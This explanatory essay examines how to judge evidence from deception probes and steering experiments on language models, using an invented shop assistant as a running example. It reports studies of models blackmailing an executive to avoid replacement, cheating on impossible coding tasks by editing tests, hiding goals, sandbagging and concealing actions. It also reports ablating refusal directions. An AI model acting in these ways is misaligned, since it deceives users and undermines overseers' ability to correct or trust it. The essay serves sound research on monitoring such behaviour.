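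Sensitivity matters more when the signal is absent. If the shop's detector caught only 2 of the 10 deceptive chats, the other 8 would seem honest because it did not flag them. The deception features in *The Secret Agenda* similarly stayed inactive during most plain lies.

### Innocent look-alikes

Some of the best-known deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. One was trained on a dataset called Instructed-Pairs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reuses the dataset's design and gives an example. The system prompt, which contains standing instructions to the model, says that the assistant is either honest or deceptive. A user asks for a fact, and the assistant's reply begins, "The planet Pluto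 was reclassified as". The reply stops before it becomes true or false, and its words are identical in both versions. The probe learns from the model's activations on those words, so it has to pick up whatever the instruction changed inside the model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues hoped that this difference would represent an intention to finish the sentence deceptively. They trained another probe on Roleplaying, a dataset of scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

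Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, that the method's headline result was a sensitivity of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. When they rebuilt the method, they found an apparent discrepancy between its published description and its released code. The description defined the threshold as the score that 1% of innocent responses exceed. The code pooled the scores of all the words and word fragments in those responses and used the score that 1% of those words and fragments exceed. With the threshold corrected, sensitivity on the Roleplaying data fell from 96% to 73.2%.

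That is a large correction, but a true positive rate of 73.2% at a false positive rate of 1% would still give a likelihood ratio of about 73. The choice of innocent cases used to measure the 1% matters much more. Cooney and colleagues set their own thresholds on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Few ordinary answers resemble deception, so a false positive rate measured on them is a poor guide to the rate among innocent cases that do.

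Gupta and colleagues tested the Apollo Instructed-Pairs and Roleplaying probes, both trained on Llama-3.3-70B, on sets of prompts in which the model might produce falsehoods but was not trying to fool anyone. In one set, the model completed facts sarcastically. In another, it played "Wrong Answers Only" and explained that the Eiffel Tower is a trellis for flamenco-dancing vines. It also answered as an alien new to Earth and as a medieval peasant, who said that the human eye can see evil spirits. For the remaining sets, the researchers took deceptive replies from the Roleplaying data and gave the model a harmless reason to repeat them. The model rehearsed the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week" as an actor, translated an employee's false claim of illness into Spanish, and paraphrased an athlete's lie about an ankle injury.

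None of the cases involved deception, so every flag was a false positive. Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of cases in the sarcasm, wrong-answers-only and recital sets and in a further set of counterfactual prompts. They flagged fewer than 36% in the alien, paraphrase and translation sets. In the medieval peasant set, the Roleplaying probe flagged 96% of cases and the Instructed-Pairs probe flagged 4%. The Roleplaying probe had the higher rate on every set.

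The low rates may make the probes look slightly better than they are. In the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so at least some of the alien's answers contained no falsehood for the probes to detect. The translation and paraphrase examples end with the model commenting on its own work, and the researchers averaged the probe's score over the whole response, so honest commentary may have lowered the average. Gupta and colleagues mention this effect as a general weakness of averaging.

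They caution that the result concerns these probes under these conditions, and may not hold for other kinds of probe, other training data or other families of models. They also don't report the threshold or the number of prompts in each set, though both are on their own checklist for authors. I would therefore not draw conclusions from the difference between, say, 87% and 95%. But the difference between 87% and 1% is too large for any plausible sample size to explain.

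The shop should expect a false positive rate below 87%, because customers rarely ask a delivery assistant to play "Wrong Answers Only". The rate in use depends on how often innocent chats resemble deception. Suppose that 2% of innocent chats do and trigger the signal 90% of the time, while the other 98% trigger it 1% of the time. The overall rate is then 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 2.8%. That is nearly three times the advertised rate, and the share of alarms that are real falls from 9% to about 3%. Almost two thirds of the false alarms come from the 2% of chats that resemble deception, so an engineer most needs to test those. In a shop, they probably include customers alleging fraud and customers asking how to spot a fake delivery message.

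Agreement between probes is not much help if they make the same mistakes. Both Apollo probes flagged nearly all the sarcastic answers, so if one flagged a sarcastic answer, a flag from the other would add almost no evidence of deception.

What counts as a false alarm also depends on the definition of deception. Von Klinski and colleagues count a falsehood told in character as a lie, so by their definition a probe is right to flag a flat-earther persona. By Gupta and colleagues' definition, that is a false alarm. But the Instructed-Pairs probe did badly even by von Klinski and colleagues' definition. Their study had models answer questions either as a helpful assistant or as one of 15 characters who deny established facts. At first the probe ranked true answers above false ones fairly well, scoring 0.86, where chance is 0.5. However, the false answers always followed a prompt such as "You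 are a staunch flat-earther." When the researchers placed true and false answers after the same prompt, the score fell to 0.44, apparently because the probe had been reacting to the character more than to the falsehood. The Roleplaying probe's score fell less, from 0.94 to 0.82.

### Newer probes and their thresholds

Probes have improved a good deal since 2025. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 transcripts of 28 kinds, and some of these probes combine information from many layers and words. The probes are meant to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of its intent.

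One of their experiments has an unusually good set of innocent cases. They trained a model to steer business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and to deny doing so. They then asked it about this goal and about goals it did not have. The model's denials look alike, but only those about Bird Labs are false. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 2% of the honest ones. That 2% is much more informative than the same rate on recipes and homework questions would be, because an honest denial is easier to mistake for a lie.

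Results varied more across eight models trained to hide a goal. The probe's ranking score (AUROC) was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last.

The AUROC summarizes a probe's performance across all thresholds, but a monitor has to use a particular one. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that use tools under pressure, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified claims. The probe caught 56.8% of cases at a false positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at a rate of 1%. A paper could therefore truthfully describe this probe as almost flawless, based on its AUROC, or as missing about four in five cases, based on its results at the 1% rate.

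Those percentages also have different denominators. The false positive rate is a share of neutral turns in a conversation, whereas the detection rate is a share of whole trajectories, the full records of what an agent did. A detector that checks every turn has many chances to make a mistake, as the test-awareness measure did with its 50 samples per transcript. When Hollinsworth and colleagues test their probes on agents with a hidden side task, they also set a threshold that 1% of innocent steps exceed. If errors at different steps were independent, an honest agent taking 50 steps would have about a 40% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. Errors within one conversation are probably not independent, so the true figure could be lower, but a reader can't calculate it from the rate per step.

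A threshold that works on one kind of text may fail on another. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and tested an Apollo-style probe on them. The probe's median balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.85 on models that had only been told to lie, but fell to 0.52, close to guessing, on the trained models. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. So the scores still partly distinguished lies from honest answers, but the threshold, set on ordinary text, was in the wrong place.

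Even confessions have a false positive rate, which differs between models. Cooney and colleagues asked the standard version of Llama-3.3-70B about four hidden traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations. It confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two Qwen models confessed on 0% to 2.5%. A reader who saw only one transcript of Llama admitting to inventing citations would probably believe the confession.

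One response to false alarms is to give up on a universal detector. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and recommends matching each probe to a narrow type of deception, even though it will miss other types. On one dataset, a well-matched probe raised the AUROC from 0.374, worse than chance, to 0.697. A probe with an AUROC of 0.697 would still produce many false alarms wherever deception is rare. Asking more specific questions also seems to help. In one set of long agent tasks, Hollinsworth and colleagues got too many false positives when they asked the model in general terms whether it had done something unrequested, so they asked about "a hidden side task" instead. The shop could ask such a specific question only if it already had some idea of what its assistant might be hiding. Hollinsworth and colleagues also warn that false positives may be a challenge in realistic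 use.

### When nobody can label the cases

Every rate so far assumes that someone knows which cases are deceptive, and for the Bird Labs model that is unclear. It was trained to promote Bird Labs only to business customers, and with users on the free tier it behaved like the original model. When free-tier users asked whether it had the hidden goal, it said no, and the probe flagged just 2% of these denials. If the denials were lies, the probe missed nearly all of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest instead that the free-tier persona may "believe" it has no such goal, in which case the probe was right not to flag them. They offer a similar explanation for the model with the AUROC of 0.63, which had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose. In support, they found that the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. The explanation may well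 be correct, but it means that whether a result counts for or against the probe depends on what the model believes, which nobody can observe.

Smith and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to building a detector of deceptive intent is a lack of examples that researchers can label with confidence. Researchers need clear cases of strategic deception to measure the detector's sensitivity, and clearly innocent cases to measure its false positive rate. Labelling is hard partly because the same behaviour can come from a plan or from a habit. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator by instinct, and a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet may have learned only that whining leads to the garden. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. To find out whether the dog is more like the opossum or the poker player, one could watch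 whether it changes its approach when its owner is plainly sceptical.

It can also be hard to tell whether a language model is being deceptive. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to assess loan applications from data biased against certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which got the bias past the monitor. It might have planned to conceal its reasons, or it might have acquired a reflex for writing harshly about some applicants. The summaries look the same in both cases, but an alarm for deception would be correct only in the first.

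Hollinsworth and colleagues target known falsehoods because these are easier to produce and label than strategic deception. Smith and colleagues consider this promising but point out that a model trained to answer wrongly after some trigger might believe the wrong answer. Even labels that look objective can be wrong. Cooney and colleagues checked a dataset in which models had supposedly lied to avoid helping a user build a weapon. Their automated reviewer disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the samples labelled as lies, so some of those samples may have been correct answers.

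Cooney and colleagues' own solution was to use models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and to keep only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They also looked for effects of the belief elsewhere. A model trained to believe that its user was a woman, but to deny knowing the user's gender, used feminine word endings when it translated the user's sentence into French. This is good evidence that the model held something like a belief. They acknowledge a drawback of selecting cases this way. Establishing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection, so the test contains only lies that some method can already detect. Unsurprisingly, the best detector on these cases was a language model that read the reasoning. The test would exclude a model that deceived people without writing down its reasons.

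Smith and colleagues conclude that a detector trained on simple cases might work well on strategic deception, but that we can't currently demonstrate it. This seems right to me about sensitivity but somewhat too pessimistic about false alarms.

Few people would say that a model deceives its reader by translating a text, so researchers can count a deception probe's alarms during translation as false positives without settling what the model believes. A high false positive rate would show that an alarm is weak evidence of intent to deceive, because it limits the likelihood ratio. Showing that an alarm is strong evidence would also require knowing the probe's sensitivity, which is how often it flags actual deception.

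### Reverse inference and the dead salmon

Neuroscientists ran into much the same problem with brain scans. Reverse inference means inferring a particular mental process from activity in a brain region. For example, a researcher who knows that a region is active when people are afraid might see it active in a new experiment and report that the participants felt fear. Russell Poldrack's 2006 critique of this practice became a standard reference. A brain region typically takes part in several mental functions, so activity there doesn't show which one is occurring. In terms of Bayes' rule, the researcher knows how often the region is active when people feel fear, but not how often it is active when they don't. An engineer who concludes from an active "deception" feature that the assistant was deceiving someone is making the same inference.

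In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) recounts that analysis methods common at the time found places in the brain whose activity seemed to track the task. These were false positives, which arose from testing a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 10,000 places has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching by accident, about ten will match.

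An engineer who searches 100,000 features for one that was active during a false delivery message will very likely find several by chance. The engineer can guard against this by choosing the feature on one set of transcripts and measuring its error rates on another.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect in a randomised version of the language model BERT. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for signs of whether each review was positive or negative. Without a correction for multiple tests, many internal measurements correlated with the review's sentiment. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

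A standard correction would remove the correlations, but a probe's success on a random network is harder to deal with. The probe probably succeeds because text keeps some of its structure even after random processing, which is also why Heap and colleagues got good label scores from randomised networks. The paper therefore recommends, as they do, comparing the trained network with a randomised copy.

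The comparison would show the engineer whether the signal depends on anything the assistant learned. It wouldn't distinguish lying from translating a lie, since a trained network may well have learned to represent deception as a topic. To make that distinction, the engineer would need to test the signal on cases that resemble deception but in which the assistant isn't deceiving anyone.

### The figures a report should give

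A report of an active signal should begin with how many cases were examined. Readers can't tell much from "The signal was active in 112 chats" unless they know whether the engineer examined 200 chats or 10,000, and whether the detector scored each chat once or at every word. Next to that number, the report should give the threshold and the data used to set it, because a threshold tested on the same cases used to choose it will look better than it is.

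A reported false positive rate should come with a description of the non-deceptive cases used to measure it. Ideally, the report gives separate rates for ordinary cases and for cases that resemble deception, since an average hides the difference. It should also give the number of cases. If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 non-deceptive chats, its true false positive rate could still be about 1%, because a detector with that rate would raise none on 300 chats about 5% of the time. Supporting a claim of 0.1% at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 chats.

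Gupta and colleagues ask in their checklist for base rates to be stated explicitly, but the expected base rate in use is the hardest figure to supply because nobody knows how often deployed models set out to deceive people. A range is still enough to show whether most alarms are likely to be real. For plain falsehoods, the engineer can instead estimate the share of real alarms directly by checking a random sample of the flagged chats against the warehouse records, but no comparable record exists for intent.

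With invented numbers, the engineer's report might read as follows:

"We scored 10,000 chats once each, and the misleading-text signal exceeded its threshold in 112, including the chat about the parcel. We had set the threshold on other chats, then tested it on 3,000 further chats that we knew to be honest, and it flagged 30 (1%). Among 150 honest chats in which the customer accused us of fraud, it flagged 45 (30%). We expect the assistant to mislead customers in between 1 and 20 of every 10,000 chats, so at least five out of six alarms are probably false."

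## Does the model act on what it represents?

Suppose the chat about the parcel is one of the engineer's real alarms, so the misleading-text signal was active and the assistant's message was misleading. The signal may still not have caused the assistant to write that message. Smoke is a reliable sign of fire, but blowing the smoke away doesn't put the fire out. To find out whether the signal had any effect on the message, the engineer has to intervene on the signal.

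### The causal ladder

Reports about the inside of a model often run three findings together: that researchers can read a concept from the activations, that changing the concept changes the model's behaviour, and that the concept caused one particular action. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, separate them with the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not license a claim on a higher one. Their example is refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmful request. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this.)

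| Rung | Question | What a positive finding licenses | What it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Researchers can decode refusal from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the result will hold for new jailbreaks |
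| Counterfactual | On this one prompt, where a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal in this case | The same change would work on other prompts |

Let *y* be refusal and *h* the activations at some layer. If the two are associated, P(*y* | *h*) differs from P(*y*), so knowing the activations helps predict whether the model refuses. In an intervention, researchers compare P(*y*) with P(*y* | do(*h* := *h′*)), where "do" means that they set the activations to *h′* themselves. Suppose an earlier layer detects danger and separately causes both the activations and the refusal. The activations would then predict refusal well, but changing them would have no effect on it.

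Joshi and colleagues don't think that decoding something from a model's activations is enough to justify saying the model "represents" it. Many researchers use the word for anything they can decode, and the wording of papers often implies stronger evidence than their methods provided. A report can avoid the ambiguity by stating that the activations "contained information about" something.

The engineer wants to know whether the signal caused this message to this customer, which is a counterfactual question. To test this, the engineer can restore the exact conversation and the same random choices, ablate the signal, and let the assistant answer again. If the false sentence disappears, the signal seems to have been responsible. But Joshi and colleagues treat it as an open question when such a rerun answers the counterfactual, because the answer depends on what the engineer holds fixed. Other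 parts of the network might produce the same falsehood when the signal is missing, and then the sentence would remain even though the signal caused it the first time.

### Information that the model may not use

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the small open model Gemma 2 2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From the fifth layer onwards, a probe separated the invented names from the real ones perfectly, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. These results don't by themselves show that the model knew there was no such country and lied about it.

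The interventions make it doubtful that the model was using the information the probe had found. A failed intervention proves little by itself, but several failed here. When the researchers steered with the difference between the average activations for invented and real names, the model refused less often and made up more answers. They also amplified a feature that was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, by up to fifty times, and the model refused no more often. Ablating the 500 neurons that best distinguished the two groups changed nothing either. A direction built from cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" helped, but only brought the rate of made-up answers down to about 40%.

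A direction that detects a feature of the output sometimes also controls it. In the same model, a single direction both detected and controlled whether the answer was wrapped in formatting marks. Adding that direction removed the marks every time, and none of 100 random directions had any effect.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call this gap a "predict/control discrepancy" and offer a hypothetical explanation. Suppose that a layer adds information about the previous word to the activation for the current word:

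*t′ᵢ* = *tᵢ* + *A tᵢ₋₁*

Here *tᵢ* and *tᵢ₋₁* are the activations for the current and previous words, and the matrix *A* rotates the copied information to keep it separate from the current word's. If the direction *v* represents toxic content, the layer's output has two directions for it, *v* for the current word and *Av* for the previous one. Suppose researchers train a probe only on the last word of each prompt, which is usually a harmless word such as "the". Any toxicity will be in the information copied from the previous word, so the probe learns *Av* and predicts well. But the model may rely mainly on *v* when it chooses its next word, and removing *Av* would then do little to reduce toxicity in the text. The best intervention would subtract some mixture *c₁v* + *c₂Av*, which researchers would have to find by experiment.

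The same problem affects deception probes. Bajwa and Poesio compared ways of finding a direction for detection and steering in Llama 3.1 8B. For deception, logistic regression, which fits a boundary between two sets of examples, gave the best detector, while subtracting one set's average from the other's gave the best direction for steering. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, it was the other way round. The best layer for steering could also come well before the best layer for detecting. So if the engineer steers with an accurate deception probe and the assistant's reply stays the same, the engineer may have used the wrong direction or the wrong layer.

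Some concepts may not have a good steering direction. Researchers often compute a steering direction by averaging the differences within many pairs of examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works less well when those differences point in different directions.

### The refusal experiments

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran a good early causal test in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models, they took the difference in average activations between harmful and harmless instructions at each layer and word position they examined, and kept the direction that worked best on separate examples. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but ablating the direction made them much more likely to comply. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma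 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

A model might also stop refusing because it is too damaged to produce sensible replies. Arditi and colleagues therefore checked whether removing the direction affected unrelated abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 79.9% on a broad test of knowledge before the removal and 79.8% after, and most other scores also stayed within the margin of error. However, scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods (from 61.8% to 59.5% for Llama 3 70B). Its questions cover subjects such as conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse to discuss, so the drop may be part of the effect on refusal. A check like this should therefore include abilities close to the behaviour in question as well as distant ones such as arithmetic.

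The researchers use "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does, and they warn that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. The yoga reply would fit "danger" fairly well, since the model justified its refusal by making up a risk.

Later work complicates the claim that refusal has a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, although steering with them has broadly similar effects. The 2024 experiments showed that one direction was enough to control refusal under the conditions tested, but such interventions can't show that it is the only direction that would work.

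### Desperation and blackmail

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026) reports a causal test of a much more emotive set of concepts. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters experience each emotion, ran the stories back through the model, and identified the pattern of activations characteristic of each word, which they called an emotion vector.

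Some of the evidence is about association. The vectors were most active on passages that clearly involved the corresponding emotion, but also responded to less obvious cues. In one example, a user told the model they had taken the painkiller Tylenol and asked for advice. As the researchers raised the stated dose towards a lethal one, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so.

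van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, looked for similar vectors in two small open models. In both, the main axis along which the vectors differed matched people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The correlations reached 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.81 for Claude. They did not steer the models, and they describe steering as the way to find out whether the models actually use this structure. Their result therefore stays on the rung of association.

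Anthropic did steer the model. One test used a version of the blackmail scenario used with Opus 4.6, in which an executive is about to replace the model and is having an affair. The "desperate" vector was active when the model read other people's desperate emails, and when it reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail. The vectors follow whichever character's emotions matter most at that point in the text, so readers can't tell from activity alone whose desperation the vector represents.

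Without steering, the model chose blackmail in 22% of cases. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, give the same figures but attribute the 72% to raising "desperate" and suppressing "calm" together. Anthropic's own summary describes the two vectors separately. If the researchers had changed both at once, nobody could tell which change raised the rate. The model tested was an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

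The other main test used programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. The "desperate" vector rose with each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat had passed the tests. Steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more often, and steering towards "calm" made it cheat less often. The cheating rate ranged from about 5% to about 70%, depending on how strongly the researchers steered with "desperate". In some of these runs the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so a reader could not have told from the transcript that anything was pushing the model towards cheating.

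Anthropic describes these findings with the term "functional emotions", which it defines as "patterns of expression and behavior modeled after human emotions", driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. The definition separates the representation, its effect and the feeling, which the everyday word "emotion" combines. The representation is the vector, and the effect is how steering with the vector changes behaviour. "Functional" refers only to the effect, and Anthropic makes no claim about the feeling.

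### Is "emotion" an observation?

The researchers observed that certain patterns of activations, derived from stories about desperate people, make blackmail and cheating more likely. Calling these patterns emotions is an interpretation. In *The Anthropic Problem*, the pseudonymous blogger theaipsychologist accepts the data but argues that researchers who start with 171 human emotion words and a system trained on human writing will find 171 human emotions, whether or not these best describe what is happening inside. The blogger suggests instead that training punishes failure, so the model has learned to escape it by any available route. But the blogger calls this "closer to a trauma response", which is also a human label, and a more dramatic one. This explanation also fits poorly with Anthropic's finding that the patterns largely come from the earlier stage of training, in which the model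 learns to predict text.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross object to the word "functional" in "functional emotions". In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these changes last for a while before fading. They see no such reorganisation in Claude, where the vectors influence the next word much as any other part of the context does. They think Anthropic has found representations of emotion *concepts*, which fall short of functional emotions. The dispute is partly about how much a state has to do to count as "functional", and more steering of the same kind wouldn't settle it. They say that evidence of sustained changes in how the model processes information would change their minds.

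The neuroscientist Nicole Rust is more relaxed about the word "emotion". In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, she compares it to a laptop's "memory", which nobody takes to involve an experience of remembering. She thinks another word would prevent confusion but admits that a better one is hard to find. "Emotion" may still mislead readers more than "memory" does, because people have had decades to get used to the technical meaning of computer memory.

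Anthropic argues that avoiding human vocabulary has drawbacks too. A model learns to predict human writing, and developers then train it to play a character, so it would be natural for the model to use what it learned about human psychology to determine what that character does next. On this view, "desperate" names a measurable pattern with demonstrable effects, and researchers who refuse to think in such terms are likely to miss important behaviour. The argument has some force, because someone thinking about desperate people would expect repeated failure to make cheating more likely and calm to make it less likely, and both turned out to be true. But researchers should also compare the word with less human alternatives that make the same predictions.

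In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared two descriptions of what drives a model to cheat, desperation and the task going badly. They had models write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, that were going well or badly, without using emotional words or stating how the task was going. The difference between the two sets gave them a direction they call "task badness". They then gave Qwen 3.6 27B a programming task with contradictory tests, on which it normally cheated 97% of the time, usually by editing the tests. Subtracting task badness lowered this to 39%, while subtracting an equal amount of desperation lowered it only to 64%. "The task is going badly" is therefore the better description of what drives cheating here, at least in this model. The direction is partly emotional, though, and when the researchers split it into an emotional part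 and a remainder, the emotional part reduced cheating more.

### The limits of steering

*Breaking Bad* also illustrates a limit of steering, which can change a signal far more than it varies naturally and so may not show what the signal does at its usual strength. In Qwen's cheating runs, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of the activations over the ten turns before the model cheated. The steering that reduced cheating to 39% subtracted 25%, about ten times the natural rise. That is much more than is needed to remove the signal, and it pushes the activations far in the opposite direction. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that natural variation in task badness probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without steering. Ablation avoids part of this problem because it removes only as much of a signal as is present, and Arditi and colleagues found it more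 precise than steering.

Large doses also have side effects. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues doubled the dose, Qwen stopped cheating altogether, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even right after a message that they had failed. It had no reason to cheat because it no longer registered that it was failing. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 5.8 points, but its scores on two other standard benchmarks, for following instructions and declining unanswerable questions, barely changed. It also still solved a solvable version of the same task every time, because there its belief that it had passed was correct and did no harm. The researchers discovered the problem only by reading what the model wrote after each failure.

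Controls help show how much of an effect is due to the labeled concept. Subtracting a random direction did not change Qwen's cheating rate, but subtracting nostalgia, which has no obvious connection with programming, lowered it from 97% to 83%. Subtracting desperation lowered it to 64%, and a report that gave only that result would lead readers to attribute to desperation some of an effect that nearly any emotion might have had. A good control can also strengthen a finding. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that steering with emotion vectors changed a model's classification of emotion in 47% of pictures, but of gender in only 2%.

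A strong and specific effect can still have several explanations. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that models represent situations, such as being an agent whose options are running out, and continue the text to fit them. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperation would also capture these situations. Steering with the vector would then work because it represents the situation.

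Peiris's evidence is mixed. Peiris argues that if desperation caused the cheating, stronger desperation should have made the model's writing look desperate, yet the writing often stayed composed. But desperate people can also keep their composure. Peiris also notes that in Anthropic's later model, Claude Mythos Preview, positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more common and negative ones made them rarer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that negative emotions drive misbehaviour. Peiris proposes a direct test, which is to measure the emotion vectors during episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Anthropic had examined some of these episodes but reported only sparse autoencoder features for them. If the emotion vectors were flat while the concealment features were active, a monitor for desperation would miss this kind of concealment.

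### From effect to intent

Steering evidence can show that a state makes an outcome more likely, but not that the outcome served a goal. Similarly, a placebo-controlled experiment could prove that alcohol makes people more likely to insult their colleagues without showing whether a particular insult was a calculated attempt to get someone to resign.

In the blackmail experiments, moderate steering towards "anger" made blackmail more frequent. Anthropic notes that with strong steering, the model instead revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its own leverage. Blackmail could help the model avoid replacement only while the affair was secret. Because the same vector pushed the model towards behaviour that fitted this goal at one strength and defeated it at another, a vector's effect on harmful behaviour is a poor guide to whether the behaviour has a purpose.

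Steering may also change something other than the motive. At the moderate dose, Qwen still recognised that the tests were impossible to pass, but in the runs where it didn't cheat, it kept submitting honest attempts until it ran out of submissions. Subtracting task badness seems to have made it more persistent. The cheating rate doesn't show whether the model wanted to deceive anyone about its work.

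Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B a business task in which it could open a competitor's finished work and copy it. The instructions left it unclear whether this was allowed. Steering with task badness did not affect how often the model copied the work. Because the model's reasoning gave no clear sign that it saw the copying as wrong, they cautiously suggest that task badness drives only intentional cheating, in which a model knowingly chooses a forbidden solution. This is possible, but the business task differed from the programming tasks in many other ways. Most of the runs that ended in copying had at most one rejection beforehand, so pressure had little time to build up. A better test would use a single task and change only whether the instructions clearly permit or forbid the shortcut.

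More generally, researchers can get evidence about intent by changing what the behaviour would achieve. Joshi and colleagues point out that a magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an ordinary one, and only a magnet reveals the difference. A change in incentives can similarly reveal a goal. If a model uses blackmail to avoid being replaced, it should do so less often when the executive has no say in the decision or when the affair is already public. When blackmail is impossible, it should try to avoid replacement in another way, such as arguing its case or copying itself elsewhere. A model that is merely continuing a dramatic story might threaten the executive in all of these versions. Shkolnikov's trading experiment changed the incentives in this way but did not measure any internal signal.

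The engineer could combine the two approaches. The shop's assistant would write to customers who can see the parcel's true location and to customers who can't, with the signal ablated in half of the chats. If false messages were common only when the customer can't check, and ablation removed mainly those, the signal would be contributing to falsehoods specifically where they can mislead someone. That would be much stronger evidence of intent than an active feature or a steering effect. It still wouldn't show whose goal the falsehood serves, so the engineer would also have to remove any instruction to keep customers happy and run the comparison again. If false messages were equally common in both groups, a habit of reassuring people would be the more likely explanation.

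Most reports will appear before anyone has done all this, and they can still state separately what the researchers found in the activations, what changed when they intervened, and what they don't know about the purpose. With invented numbers, the engineer might write:

"The misleading-text signal was above its threshold while the assistant wrote that the parcel had left the warehouse. When we reran this chat 200 times with the signal ablated, the assistant made the false claim in 22% of runs, compared with 61% when we changed nothing and 60% when we ablated a random direction. With the signal ablated, it answered other customers' questions as accurately as before. We don't know whether it made the claim to mislead the customer, because we haven't yet tested whether it would make the claim if she could see where the parcel was."

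## How can a report state the strength of its evidence, and do papers do so?

The engineer's last report separates what the signal contained, what changed when the engineer ablated it, and what nobody has tested. The shop's manager, who has to decide whether to switch the assistant off, may still ask how strong the evidence is. Medicine has standard scales for rating the strength of evidence. Researchers proposed several for interpretability in 2026, but the field has not agreed on one.

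### Three levels of evidence

Gupta and colleagues sort evidence into three levels by what researchers can claim from it. The levels are meant for research on AI failures that people describe in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation.

| Level | Form of claim | Evidence required | Decisions it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | In this setting, by this measure, the behaviour occurs at this rate | Outputs that match a stated definition | Monitoring, further investigation, disclosure in the model's documentation |
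| Functional | In realistic use, the behaviour reliably has this harmful effect | The same effect across different prompts, users and settings, normally confirmed with people if it concerns people | A stronger case for restricting the model's use or for outside regulation |
| Causal-mechanistic | The behaviour happens because of this factor | Interventions, and tests of other explanations | Safety arguments that must hold in new conditions |

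In the parcel story, the engineer would have behavioural evidence after comparing 10,000 chats with the warehouse records and finding 40 false delivery messages. Functional evidence would require showing that customers believed the messages and acted on them, perhaps by waiting an extra week before asking for a refund. Another language model labelling the messages as misleading would not normally be enough. In the rerun, ablating the signal cut false claims from 61% to 22%, which is causal-mechanistic evidence that the signal contributed to one message.

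Gupta and colleagues cite work that meets the two more demanding standards. Researchers have measured how recommendation algorithms push people towards extreme opinions, which is functional evidence because it concerns an effect on people, not the algorithm's intent. Their example of causal-mechanistic evidence is the refusal study by Arditi and colleagues.

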